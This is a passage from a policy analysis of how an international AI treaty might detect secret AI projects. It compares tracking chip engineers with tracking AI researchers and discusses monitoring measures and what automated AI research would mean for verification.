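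Scher and colleagues also consider an agreement that would shut down the chip supply chain. They think a country might then need a decade or more to build the AI infrastructure it wanted, but they don't say whether this assumes that the old engineers are still available. A shutdown would make chip engineers much more like Iraq's centrifuge specialists. They would have no lawful fab in which to practise, so their skill would decay, and a gathering of them at one site would be much more suspicious. Tracking them would therefore make much more sense than it would under a treaty that leaves the fabs open. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the fabs open, because they think inspectors can monitor the chips and the world would otherwise lose the benefit of using them.

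### Whether AI researchers fit the argument better

AI researchers need computers but not their own fab, so counting fabs and lithography machines does little to restrain them once the chips exist. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of those innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, whose treaty would let anyone keep that many outside monitored facilities. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of this size.

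The main reason to doubt that experienced people make a secret project faster is that they may have to wait for materials or equipment. Weapons veterans may save no time if their government has to wait years for uranium, and chip engineers may have to wait for a machine. This doesn't apply to AI researchers, who can begin at once with a few computers. Most of them would eventually need more computers, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect. Until then, skilled people may be the scarcest thing a secret research project needs.

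AI researchers may also be few enough to follow. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom AI developers credited for several well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But an early research project could be much smaller, and a team of fifty has a good chance of keeping its secret even at the higher rate in the table. Researchers' skills might therefore make them more worth watching than fab workers, but they might be less likely to expose a project.

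How much of AI researchers' skill is tacit is doubtful. Experienced researchers presumably have a better sense of which small results will hold up in a large model, and they may not be able to explain it fully. But much of what they know is explicit. Scher points out that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to protect. A useful trick may fit in an email, and a colleague who receives the code can run it. Physicists who tried to build lasers from published papers had a much harder time. A researcher who moves to a secret project may be most valuable when she explains what her old laboratory was doing, after which others can continue without her.

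Innocent work is a problem here too, because the draft treaty would allow research on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other specific uses, and many of the people doing it would have skills that banned research also needs. To tell permitted research from banned research, Scher considers placing auditors inside AI organisations, putting monitoring software on researchers' work devices and making them work in secure rooms without their phones. These measures are much more intrusive than tracking where someone works, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. He also expects a legal ban alone to cut work on the most advanced AI to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative.

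The case for watching AI researchers may not last long. AI companies are trying to automate their work, and in June 2026 Scher still considered people important to it but expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. He argues that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need only computing power. The necessary skill would then be in software that anyone with the file and enough chips could copy, which makes it explicit knowledge even if nobody could put it into words. A government could run such a project with a few managers and technicians, without the researchers on an inspector's list, and very few employees could expose it.
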